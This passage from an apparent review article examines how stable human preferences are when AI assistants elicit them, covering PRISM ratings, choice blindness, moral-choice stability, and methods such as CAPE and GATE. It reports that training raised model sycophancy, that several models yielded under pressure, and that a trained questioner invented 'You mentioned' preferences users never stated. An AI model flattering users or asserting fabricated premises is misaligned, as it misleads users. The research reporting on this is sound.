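| Framing | Ask the same question in other words | She constructed her answer from the wording |
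| Order | Put the gentle version first instead of the blunt one | She settled for the first acceptable option |
| Cross-item | Ask about frankness on plot, style and grammar | She has no coherent view, or one that is still forming |

For the temporal, framing and order checks, the score is the share of repeated items on which her answers match or come within some margin, such as 15 points. The cross-item check uses the correlation between her answers to related questions. The published experiments included only the temporal and framing checks.

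The checks are meant to sort answers into four types: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, genuine preferences (fully settled or not), and measurement artifacts, which are answers that went wrong because the person misread the task or wasn't paying attention.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these types by hand to the 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same response from the same model:

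- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who could have seen it as balanced or as evasive.
- Four were measurement artifacts, such as a 47 and a 1 for a response that merely repeated the prompt.
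- One was a genuine but unsettled preference, about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, since the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The labels are also interpretations. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were labelled non-attitudes. The researchers take this as a sign that their categories work, but their coding rules already treated a greeting as something nobody could plausibly have a preference about, so the result was close to guaranteed. The inconsistent ratings of the greeting could also come from comparison, because PRISM participants often rated several answers together, and "Hi there!" may look poor beside a warmer reply and excellent beside a broken one.

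### What happens when inconsistent people are left out

A developer might drop people whose answers are unstable. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

It flipped because the inconsistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave prompts harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, and a person's inconsistency correlated with their average harm score at −0.65. The researchers conclude that the instability is not random noise around a shared opinion, since noise would not shift scores in one direction.

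That conclusion seems right, but it does not mean the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so a strict rater can look steady just because the scale stops at 100. Lenient raters who judge case by case have scores in the middle, which have more room to vary. Dropping these raters may remove a point of view rather than noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the ratings.

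They also found no easy way to identify inconsistent people in advance. Demographics, ideology and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in consistency. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention wasn't the only cause.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces and then explain their choice. On some trials they secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time. In the other cases they explained, often in confident detail, why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

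*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the same swap with AI responses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses and, for half of them, explained their choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Workers failed to notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One worker had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the next page showed the other response, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

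Poor memory could produce the same result. The workers had just read two short texts on a subject they may not have cared about, and the next page showed only one of them, with nothing to compare it to. A person who has forgotten which text she picked can't notice a swap, however real her preference was when she clicked. Wu had language models sort the written explanations by which response they described:

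| Explanation | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Fitted the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the response shown in its place | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In a third of the trials, then, people remembered enough to describe their real choice but did not object to the wrong one. Forgetting can't explain those cases. Wu interprets them as a kind of implicit detection, and cites a study of pupil size in which some people seemed to register a swap without reporting it. But workers who wrote from memory and never reread the page would produce the same result. People clearly argued for the response they had rejected in only about a fifth of the trials. The experiment did not test memory directly by asking people, after the same short delay, which of the two responses they had picked.

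The pairs may also have been close calls. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and people have little reason to guard a choice they hardly cared about. So the 91 percent is a poor measure of how many preferences are unreal. It is better evidence about confirmation. If an assistant wrongly records that the writer likes blunt comments and then asks her why, she may well supply a reason, and the system will take it as support. (Swapped choices can also change what people choose afterwards, which matters for stored profiles.)

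### Noise or a change of mind

The most thorough data on repeated value judgments come from kidney allocation, a harder subject than chat responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices recurred across sessions. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, answers to easy cases stayed the same about 99 percent of the time. In cases that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

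Carelessness does not explain this instability well. After each choice, people saw which patient was about to receive the kidney and could go back, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of trials. They also spent longer on answers that differed from their usual choice. In one case, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. The best predictor of instability was how closely matched the options were, given the weight each person placed on facts such as years of life gained.

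In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version. They recruited 1,410 people and analyzed the 404 who completed at least three of five sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session had 60 choices, including six repeated cases that appeared twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case.

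Two answers to the same question will conflict more often than these rates suggest. If a person departs from her usual answer with probability q, and each answer is independent, two answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.2, an assistant that asked her the same hard question twice would get contradictory answers 32 percent of the time.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked whether the models agreed. They agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The researchers then split the participants by whether their answers and their models were stable:

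- Those with stable models and unstable answers kept weighing many facts in much the same way. They apparently had a steady method that gave unsteady results on close calls.
- Those with unstable answers and unstable models changed how much each fact mattered from session to session. Models of their individual choices made errors 16 percentage points more often than models of the most stable group, and for most starting sessions the errors grew with time.
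- Those with stable answers, whether or not their models were stable, came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on.

The last pattern shows why it is hard to separate noise from moral change. Suppose a participant starts out weighing eight facts about each patient and ends up looking mainly at years of life gained. She may be tired and taking a shortcut, in which case her early answers represent her better. Or deciding the cases may have taught her what she thinks matters, in which case her later answers do. Her choices would be the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system can't tell from choices alone which changes it should follow, and would also need to learn people's reasons.

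Some of the apparent change comes from the method. Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to choices generated by a fixed rule, and even those models agreed with one another on only about 89 percent of new cases. Models of the same real person from different sessions agreed on 80 percent, and models of different people on 73 percent. Real people were therefore less consistent than the fixed rule, but the method alone would have produced more than half of the gap between 80 and 100 percent. Similarly, if a user's profile seems to change between two short conversations, some of that change may come from how the profile was inferred.

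Both studies tested members of the public on hypothetical cases. Each repeat shuffled the patients and the list of facts, so the new order may have caused some of the changes in people's answers. Still, their answers were steady in easy cases but not in close calls. The writer's choice between a blunt comment and a gentle one may be a close call.

### What people say and what they reward

If judgments are this noisy, we also need to know how much of them is specific to the person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with what the same people rewarded in 29,347 ratings. The participants had said how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety.

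The size of the gap depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a sign of informative content. On average, people who said a quality mattered more to them did not favor responses with its textual sign any more than others did. The researchers then measured each quality by other participants' impressions of the model behind each response. With this measure, people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. The effect was small, at around one point on the 100-point scale for typical differences in both stated importance and perceived strength. A stated wish for "factual" answers therefore carries some information, but a system cannot work out from it which words to write.

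People also rewarded length, which the survey had not asked about, though participants sometimes brought it up in their comments. A response one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, the strongest association of any textual feature. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their priorities among the seven abstract qualities did not predict how much weight they gave it. If the writer types "three comments at most", the assistant probably learns more about how long its feedback should be than it would from a "conciseness" slider.

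Chen and colleagues found that people differ in the weight they give to length, and that part of the difference persists across conversations, so a profile should record a user's preference about length. On their scale, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in eleven prefers the shorter answer, other things being equal.

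That person is hard to identify. Participants had a median of six conversations. When the researchers randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights from each, the correlation between the two estimates averaged just 0.02 across all features. This is consistent with the finding that people differ. In simulations with real and lasting differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was still only 0.044, because three conversations provide so little information about one person.

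A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much history a system would need. If estimates from one batch of conversations have reliability r, then k such batches have reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.044, reliability reaches 0.5 at about k = 22, or roughly 65 conversations. A user's tastes might change before then. The formula also assumes that the system learns only from ratings, but asking the user directly about length could be much quicker.

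Chen and colleagues then tested whether personal information helps to predict which of two responses someone will rate higher. A model trained on everybody's ratings got 65.8 percent of pairs right. The changes from there, in percentage points, were:

| Added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own requests about length and format | +0.13 |
| The person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 |
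| The person's weights on textual features | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, combined with textual features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A better method for the pooled data, with nothing personal | +1.11 |

Only one of the personal additions, the requests, gave a gain distinguishable from zero, and the researchers did not correct for having made a dozen comparisons. A better model of people in general helped more than eight times as much, so a good prior is more useful than a detailed profile for someone with only a few conversations on record.

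These numbers have limits. The PRISM models had instructions to keep answers under 50 words, which left little room for preferences about length or depth to show. The rules for detecting requests caught only about a fifth of them. Personal weights also slightly improved predictions of the actual scores, though not predictions of the winner.

### The same people two years later

Kirk and colleagues showed each of 530 returning PRISM participants the description of ideal AI behavior they had written in 2023, about two years earlier. Ninety-two percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 percent over the same period, so the descriptions apparently held up after a good deal of added experience with the models.

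But agreeing with a statement is easier than producing it again, and Wu's workers accepted even text they had rejected when a page told them they had chosen it. Given the option, 47 percent of the returning participants edited their descriptions, mostly in small ways. A stricter test would have asked them to write a new description before seeing the old one. The people who came back may also be steadier than the two-thirds who did not.

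The main experiment tested whether personal data from 2023 produced a better model in 2025. Kirk and colleagues compared four versions of Llama, Meta's open model, without telling participants which was which. The first was the standard model, and the second had further training on all the PRISM ratings pooled together. The third had the same training plus a learned code for each participant. The fourth had no extra training but was given a written description of the user, based on either demographics or a summary of that person's PRISM data.

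| Version | Picked as best first response | Rating after the conversation, against the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training plus personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on other people's ratings. The personal code added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and its advantage in the final rankings was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues also found tiny gains from personalization, but both results use ratings from the same PRISM participants. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences overlap more than one might expect in such a diverse group. They also warn against reading too much into the failure of the written descriptions. The models were small, the prompts were not optimized, and much of the disadvantage went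 away once they accounted for that version's shorter responses.

Automated graders also scored the models as more sycophantic (prone to flattery and unwarranted agreement) and more inclined to act like a friend after the extra training. Participants rewarded both traits. Among conversations of equal length, each additional point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with 2.25 more points of approval. A stable preference can therefore still be a bad guide. The writer might choose the flattering comment every week, whatever the order or wording, and pass all four consistency checks without her essays improving.

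### Stand-ins for real users

Because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, many researchers test personalization on simulated users, as Bose and colleagues did with their cold-start method. Kirk and colleagues built a simulated twin of each participant by giving that person's profile to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. When the twins held their own conversations, as a group they ranked the four versions in the same order as the humans did.

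The twins were much worse at matching individuals. Twins given the participant's actual conversations picked the same favorite as the participant 40 percent of the time, and those that held their own conversations did so 32 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent, and the participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69 percent of the time. The twins also had a strong position bias. Those that held their own conversations ranked the first model in the list best in 45 percent of trials and the last model best in 7 percent, while humans showed only a slight preference for the last position. The twins were also more polite, more talkative about themselves and more alike than the people they simulated. More advanced simulators may do better, but success on twins like these does not show that a method can infer a real person's values.

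Language models are not reliable about their own choices either. Wu had fifteen models compare two responses, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly but pressed the models to reconsider, the median model yielded in 91 percent of cases.

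### Do people mind being asked?

Since ratings and behavior reveal little about one person in a short time, an assistant may have to ask users about their preferences, and people seem fairly willing to share them. Kirk and colleagues had participants judge six ways of personalizing an AI for usefulness, comfort and respect for their autonomy. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences and ratings, scored 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences without asking. Chat history fell in between, because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control. They liked inferences from their psychological traits or bodily responses least.

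However, the survey did not account for the effort of answering questions. Its participants had twice signed up for paid studies that consisted largely of questions about their preferences, so they may be more patient with such questions than a writer who has just pasted in her essay.

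## How a system chooses which questions to ask

Users will answer only a few questions before they lose patience, so an assistant has to choose those questions well. Engineers call this active querying. It usually runs as a loop:

1. Start from a prior over the kinds of user this might be.
2. Score every question the system could ask by how much its answer should help.
3. Ask the question with the best score.
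4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the budget of questions runs out or another answer would change little.
6. Predict the whole profile, including preferences the system never asked about, and write the response to fit.

A fixed questionnaire would skip steps 2 and 3. In the loop, each answer can change which question comes next.

### Scoring a question

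A common score is information gain, the expected reduction in the system's uncertainty from asking a question. Entropy measures the uncertainty. If there are several kinds of user and the system gives kind k the probability pₖ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

It is 0 when the system is certain and 1 when two kinds are equally likely. The system can't know the answer in advance, so it works out how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer and averages the results. Write z for the kind of user and v for her answer to question c. Then

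gain(c) = H(z) − Σᵥ P(v) H(z | v).

In the earlier invented example, 30 percent of writers want blunt feedback, and 80 percent of those writers and 20 percent of the rest say yes to "Should I be blunt?" The entropy starts at 0.881 bits. A yes has a probability of 38 percent and would raise the estimated probability that the writer wants blunt feedback from 30 to 63 percent. This would increase the uncertainty, raising the entropy to 0.949 bits, because 63 percent is closer to 50 than 30 percent is. A no has a probability of 62 percent and would lower the entropy to 0.459 bits. The average entropy after an answer, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.645 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.236 bits.

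Suppose the assistant could instead ask "Should I comment on every paragraph?", and 60 percent of writers who want bluntness would say yes, along with 30 percent of the others. The same calculation gives a gain of only 0.057 bits, so the assistant should ask about bluntness.

Her answer also changes the system's estimate for the question it skipped. Before she answers, the chance that she wants comments on every paragraph is 39 percent. A yes to bluntness raises it to 49 percent and a no lowers it to 33 percent. All these figures depend on the assumed rates of saying yes, and the next section covers what happens when those rates are wrong.

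### Learning which preferences go together

Bose and colleagues built their cold-start method, CAPE (called Pep in the first version), around this loop. Before CAPE interacts with a new user, it learns from other users' complete profiles, which contain preference scores from 1 to 5 on criteria such as conversational tone, humor and formal definitions. For each task, CAPE considers 15 criteria and asks the user about five of them.

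The researchers tried two versions of z, the hidden variable that stands for the user. One version divides the population into types, like the two kinds of writer above but with more of them. After each answer, the system updates the probability that the user belongs to each type. It predicts the answer to a question it hasn't asked by averaging the answers expected from each type, weighted by these probabilities.

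The other version worked better on every dataset and produced the main results. It uses Bayesian linear regression, and z is a record of the user's answers so far. A separate regression for each criterion predicts the user's score from that record and gives the variance of the prediction. A question's information gain is the total amount by which its answer should reduce the variance of the other predictions. The model has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the language models it was tested against.

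In one example, two simulated users ask why somebody might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both about conversational tone, and the first user answers 5 while the second answers 1. In the profiles CAPE learned from, people who dislike a conversational tone tend to like formal definitions, so it asks the second user about those next. It asks the first about humor. After five questions, it has found all three preferences that matter to each user. A language model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's three preferences and none of the second's.

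Reinforcement learning did badly here because it learns by trial and error from a single reward at the end of each conversation. That reward measures how well the final response fitted the user, so it doesn't show which of the five questions helped.

### How much the questions added

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical questions, competition mathematics, social situations and common-sense questions. The simulated users came from *PrefDisco*, a benchmark by Li, Bose and colleagues (2025). After the questions, a language model wrote a response to fit the predicted profile, and another model graded it against the user's true profile. On the scale below, a generic response scores 0 and a response written using the full profile scores 100.

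| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Language model told to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |

The paper's abstract compares a score of 80.8 with five questions to 68.5 for reinforcement learning, which makes the questions look more valuable than they were. A system that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 75.5, so it also beat reinforcement learning. Asking five questions added about 5 points.

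Most of those 5 points came from the model of the population. When the researchers removed the learned correlations between preferences, scores stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. With the correlations, five randomly chosen questions closed 21 percent of the gap between the population average and the full profile. Five adaptively chosen questions closed 24 percent, about as much as six random ones. On the grader's original five-point scale, random choice scored 0.01 below the best adaptive rule in every domain. In three of the four domains, the best rule was to favor questions whose answers are hardest to predict, which is simpler than information gain.

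So the inference from an answer mattered far more than the choice of question. Chen and colleagues found something similar in human ratings, where a better model of people in general helped more than anything specific to the individual. But language models had generated the personas in CAPE's test and their preferences, under instructions to keep each persona consistent across problems. Some of the correlations CAPE learned may therefore reflect which tastes language models tend to put together. If the personas were also more alike than real people, as Kirk and colleagues found with their simulated twins, the test would overstate how well the population average works.

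CAPE's rules all look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are worth asking because of the follow-up they make possible. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches over whole sequences of questions and answers to find such questions. Bose and colleagues expect this to add little in their setting, because choosing questions at random did almost as well as the best rule.

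### Letting a language model write the questions

CAPE can only ask about criteria on its list. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, removed that limit with a method called GATE, which they first released in 2023. GATE gives a language model the conversation so far and tells it to write the most informative next question. It doesn't calculate information gain, so the choice rests on the model's judgment. The researchers tried three kinds of question with GPT-4:

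- examples to judge, such as whether the user would read a made-up article about fusion cuisine
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether she enjoys articles about health
- open-ended questions, such as what her hobbies are and why she likes them

The test of GATE had 388 participants, who each spent up to five minutes on one method and one subject: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some answered GATE's questions, and others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For articles, further groups judged real examples from a news dataset. Everyone then judged a set of test cases, such as 28 situations in which somebody steals bread, and GPT-4 predicted those judgments from the participant's earlier answers. A method scored well if it quickly led GPT-4 to give high probabilities to the participant's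 actual judgments.

Open-ended questions beat every alternative for articles and beat the written paragraphs for email addresses. For judgments about stealing bread, they did about as well as the paragraphs. Part of GATE's advantage was speed. Once everyone had used the full five minutes, it was still generally ahead, but not always by a statistically significant margin.

Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge an example or say yes or no. Those who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

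The researchers also asked people how much the chatbot had raised points they had not considered. Ratings were higher for stolen bread and email addresses than for articles, perhaps because those subjects have trickier edge cases. Raising a new point helps if the person would have cared about it anyway. But someone who has never thought about whether the bread would otherwise go to waste may start to weigh it because the chatbot brought it up.

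Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked whether the conversations had shifted people's views. For each test case, they compared the share of yes answers among people who had used GATE with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and found no overall difference. That makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the group totals. Writing a paragraph is also a form of elicitation, and no group judged the cases without doing either first.

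Free-form questioning can also follow an early answer too closely. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, an open model, one user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction and got more than ten questions about it. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about articles on how running builds resilience in challenging times.

### Asking for comparisons

Some systems ask no questions in words and have the user choose between pairs of options. Preferential Bayesian optimization is the standard way to choose the pairs. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, applied it to people looking for a home. Their model assumes that each home has some utility u for the user, which the system doesn't know, and that she picks home a over home b with probability

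P(a over b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / σ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in her choices. If the two homes have the same utility, she is equally likely to pick either. If the utility of a is higher by σ, she picks it 84 percent of the time. Each choice also changes the estimates for homes she hasn't seen, because the model assumes that similar homes have similar utilities.

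The system picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility, E[max(u(a), u(b))]. Suppose it assigns two homes a utility of 5 each with certainty, so that pair scores 5. Two other homes are each equally likely to be worth 3 or 7, independently of each other. Their average is also 5, but there is a three in four chance that at least one is worth 7, so that pair scores 6. The rule therefore favors homes that are promising but uncertain.

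Eichelbeck and colleagues also had a language model interview the user first, to give the system a better prior. They tested the method on home listings from Madrid with simulated users. After 25 choices, it put 61 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 54 percent for standard preferential Bayesian optimization and about 50 percent for guessing. The interview added almost nothing, since a fixed prior that the researchers wrote by hand reached 60.5 percent. How the system used the interview mattered more. Accuracy fell from 61 to 49 percent when the language model had to assign exact weights to the features of a home instead of ranking them by importance.

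### When asking makes the response worse

The 29 percent figure that Bose and colleagues cite for failed attempts at elicitation comes from the *PrefDisco* benchmark. Li, Bose and colleagues tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 on ten sets of problems, using 100 invented personas. Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the persona, after a conversation in which it could ask questions, and with the full profile. A grader scored how well each response matched each relevant preference, and the overall score weighted those grades by how much each preference mattered to the persona.

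In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29 percent), the responses after questioning matched the personas less well than generic responses did. The share of individual conversations that went wrong could be higher or lower. The share of combinations also depends on the version of the test. An earlier workshop paper, also called *PrefDisco*, put it at 42.6 percent with 22 models. Newer models may do better.

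Li, Bose and colleagues attribute much of the failure to asking too few questions. The models asked fewer than 1.5 on average, although they had five turns, and conversations with more questions tended to produce better matches. But the researchers had instructed the models to start with "one or two clarifying questions", which may explain the low average. More questions also did not always help. When the researchers required two, four or eight questions, responses matched the personas better on social problems but worse on mathematical and scientific ones.

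The researchers also suspect that models overcorrect, changing parts of a response that were already fine. For example, a writer who says she likes directness may get a critique with all the useful encouragement removed.

Personalization also made the answers less accurate. The models got 65.2 percent of problems right with no information about the persona, 61.8 percent with the full profile and 60.1 percent after asking questions. Most of the loss came from adapting the answer rather than from the conversation, since accuracy fell 3.4 points even when the models had the profile from the start.

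### What the tests take for granted

One of the *PrefDisco* personas is a 70-year-old floral designer from Hanoi who needs help with a problem about percentages at a school party. Her profile lists 23 weighted preferences about the explanation and gives gardening analogies the top score of 5. These preferences are set before the assistant asks about them, but a real floral designer has probably never considered whether she wants percentages explained through gardening and would have to construct an answer when asked.

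The simulated users in CAPE's test work in the same way. Each is a language model given a list of preferences and instructed to answer consistently from the list, to make up no other preferences, and to report no strong preference about anything else. Real people sometimes construct preferences on the spot, so the test excludes the behavior that makes elicitation difficult.

Other methods share this assumption. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to move from general questions to specific ones. They took full profiles of people's taste in films, deleted one piece at a time, starting with the most specific, and taught the model to ask for whatever was missing. Their simulated user holds the complete profile and answers "I don't know" when the profile doesn't contain an answer.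 The order of the questions is central to this design, but the simulated user relies on the same profile throughout, so early questions cannot change its preferences. Wang and colleagues explicitly postulate an "intrinsic preference model" behind the participant's choices and treat each comparison as independent of the others. Despite their paper's title, the system constructs its own model of the user, not the user's preferences.

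Suppose one assistant asks the writer "Should I be blunt?" and another asks "Should I be harsh?" A simulated writer whose profile gives frankness a 4 out of 5 will report a 4 to both. The assistants will then predict the same profile and get the same score. A real writer might say yes to "blunt" and no to "harsh", in which case at least one assistant would be wrong about her. The simulation can't show which, because its answers depend only on the profile and the topic:

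- simulated answer = f(profile, topic)
- real answer = f(profile, topic, frame, earlier questions)

A system that scores high can therefore recover an existing profile from a few honest reports. The test is useful because a system that fails with such cooperative users is unlikely to do better with real ones. But a system that asks badly slanted questions could score just as high. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't test noisy, inconsistent or evolving preferences.

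Eichelbeck and colleagues note that their simulated users sometimes gave inconsistent answers. Their model treats inconsistency as random noise, but a slanted question pushes many people's answers in the same direction.

A simulated user can also fail to expose a bad question. Bose and colleagues trained one questioner that opened every question with "You mentioned" or "You also mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never expressed. The simulated user answered as if the claim were true, so training didn't discourage the habit. A real person might object, or might accept the claim, as most of Wu's workers did when a page misreported their choice.

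GATE's participants were real people, so the wording of its questions could affect their answers. But the researchers scored its predictions against judgments that the same people made right after the questions. If a question about fusion cuisine gave someone a passing interest in food writing, she might then pick the food articles, and a prediction that she would do so would be scored as correct even though the question had created the preference.

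## How question effects mislead the inference

Standard models of choice treat inconsistent answers as true preferences plus noise. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, model a person's apparent liking for a gamble as its true utility to her plus a random error, which they attribute to causes such as limited attention, mood or a misread question. Such noise can explain why people are only about 75 to 85 percent consistent in risky choices, a figure Chen and Liu cite, but not why a slanted question shifts answers in one direction.

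### Adding the frame to the answer

A frame effect needs its own term. Let y be the answer, θ the preference, b(f) the amount by which frame f pushes the answer, and ε noise that averages zero:

y = θ + b(f) + ε.

Suppose the writer's preferred bluntness is 5 on a slider from 1 to 10, a leading question adds 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. Nine independent answers will average about 7, with a standard error of 0.5. A system that leaves out b(f) will be 95 percent sure that she wants between 6 and 8. After a hundred answers, the range narrows to 6.7 to 7.3. More answers average out the noise but not b(f), which is the same in every answer, so the average approaches θ + b(f). The data would look the same if she wanted a 7 and the question had no effect, or if she wanted a 3 and it added 4.

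A constant b(f) is the simplest case. In the contingent weighting model, the task changes how much each attribute counts, so the task's effect also depends on the options. People also differ in how easily a question sways them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much damage a wrong model of behavior can do. In the worst case it is severe. They constructed small biases, placed on exactly the actions in the data, that made the inferred goals badly wrong. They also proved a more hopeful result for models that meet a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, which such contrived biases violate. The expected squared error is then at most

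(2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the assumed behavior and the real behavior, and c measures how sharply behavior pins down the preference. In the slider example with normally distributed noise of variance σ², D is b(f)²/2σ² and c is 1/σ², so the limit comes to b(f)². The slider's error reaches that limit exactly. A small frame effect therefore does limited damage, and a better model of the frame reduces it. More answers don't, since their number appears nowhere in the limit.

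### One leading question

With yes-or-no questions, the same problem affects the probabilities of each answer. Suppose half of all writers want blunt feedback and half want gentle feedback. The assistant asks, "You want me to be blunt, don't you?" Ninety percent of the writers who want blunt feedback say yes, but so do 60 percent of those who want gentle feedback, because agreeing is easy. The system assumes these rates are 90 and 20 percent, which it might have learned from simulated users, whose answers don't depend on the wording.

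Each yes should multiply the odds that she wants bluntness by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, but the system multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

| Her answers | System's probability that she wants bluntness | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three yeses, independent for each type of writer | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Three yeses, the later two copying the first | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| One no | 0.11 | 0.20 |

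If she repeats herself only to seem consistent, the second and third answers add nothing, yet the system counts them in full.

The wrong rates also distort the choice of question. Under the system's assumptions, the leading question has an expected information gain of 0.40 bits, but the true value is 0.09 bits. Suppose the assistant could instead ask a neutral question to which 80 percent of the blunt type and 20 percent of the gentle type say yes, and the system has those rates right. The neutral question has an expected gain of 0.28 bits, about three times the leading question's true value, but the system picks the leading question because it estimates that question's gain at 0.40 bits.

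Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness in general terms in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*. The system uses its assumed probabilities for each answer both to forecast which answers will come and to update after an answer. When those probabilities are wrong, information gain can favor questions that only look informative. The error could also make a good question look useless, but a system that always picks the top-scoring question from a long list will tend to pick questions whose scores are too high.

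### Asking the opposite

The assistant could follow up with the mirror image: "You want me to be gentle, don't you?" If the slant is equally strong, 90 percent of the gentle type and 60 percent of the blunt type say yes. For a writer who says yes to both questions, the odds are

(0.9/0.6) × (0.6/0.9) = 1,

so she is back to even. The system reaches the same result with its wrong rates, since 4.5 × (1/4.5) is also 1. It doesn't need to know how strong the slant is, only that it is the same in both directions. If she says yes to "blunt" and no to "gentle", the correct probability is 0.86 and the system's is 0.97, which is overconfident but much less misleading than before.

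The pair also reveals the faulty assumption. The system's rates imply that 18 percent of writers should say yes to both questions, but 54 percent do. A developer who looked at the totals would notice the difference.

The inference assumes that a user's first answer doesn't influence her second. But a writer who has just agreed to bluntness may reject gentleness to avoid contradicting herself, and the system would then count one piece of evidence as two.

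### From one answer to a whole profile

A biased answer also skews predictions about topics the assistant never raises. Suppose, as before, that 60 percent of the blunt type want comments on every paragraph, compared with 30 percent of the gentle type. Before any questions, the chance that the writer wants them is 45 percent. One yes to the leading question should raise it to 48 percent, but the system raises it to 55. After three yeses, where the second and third only repeat the first, the correct figure is still 48 percent, but the system's is 60.

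CAPE, the cold-start method of Bose and colleagues, relies on such inferences for ten of its fifteen criteria, and its formula for the probability of an answer has no term for the question's wording. In the regression version, if a slanted question raises an answer by one point and that answer has a weight of 0.4 in predicting how much the user likes humor, the prediction rises by 0.4 points.

The population data can be slanted as well. Suppose a developer estimates the prior from thousands of earlier writers, all of whom got the leading question. Seventy-five percent said yes. A system that assumes rates of 90 and 20 percent looks for the share p of blunt types that would produce this:

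0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.75, which gives p ≈ 0.79.

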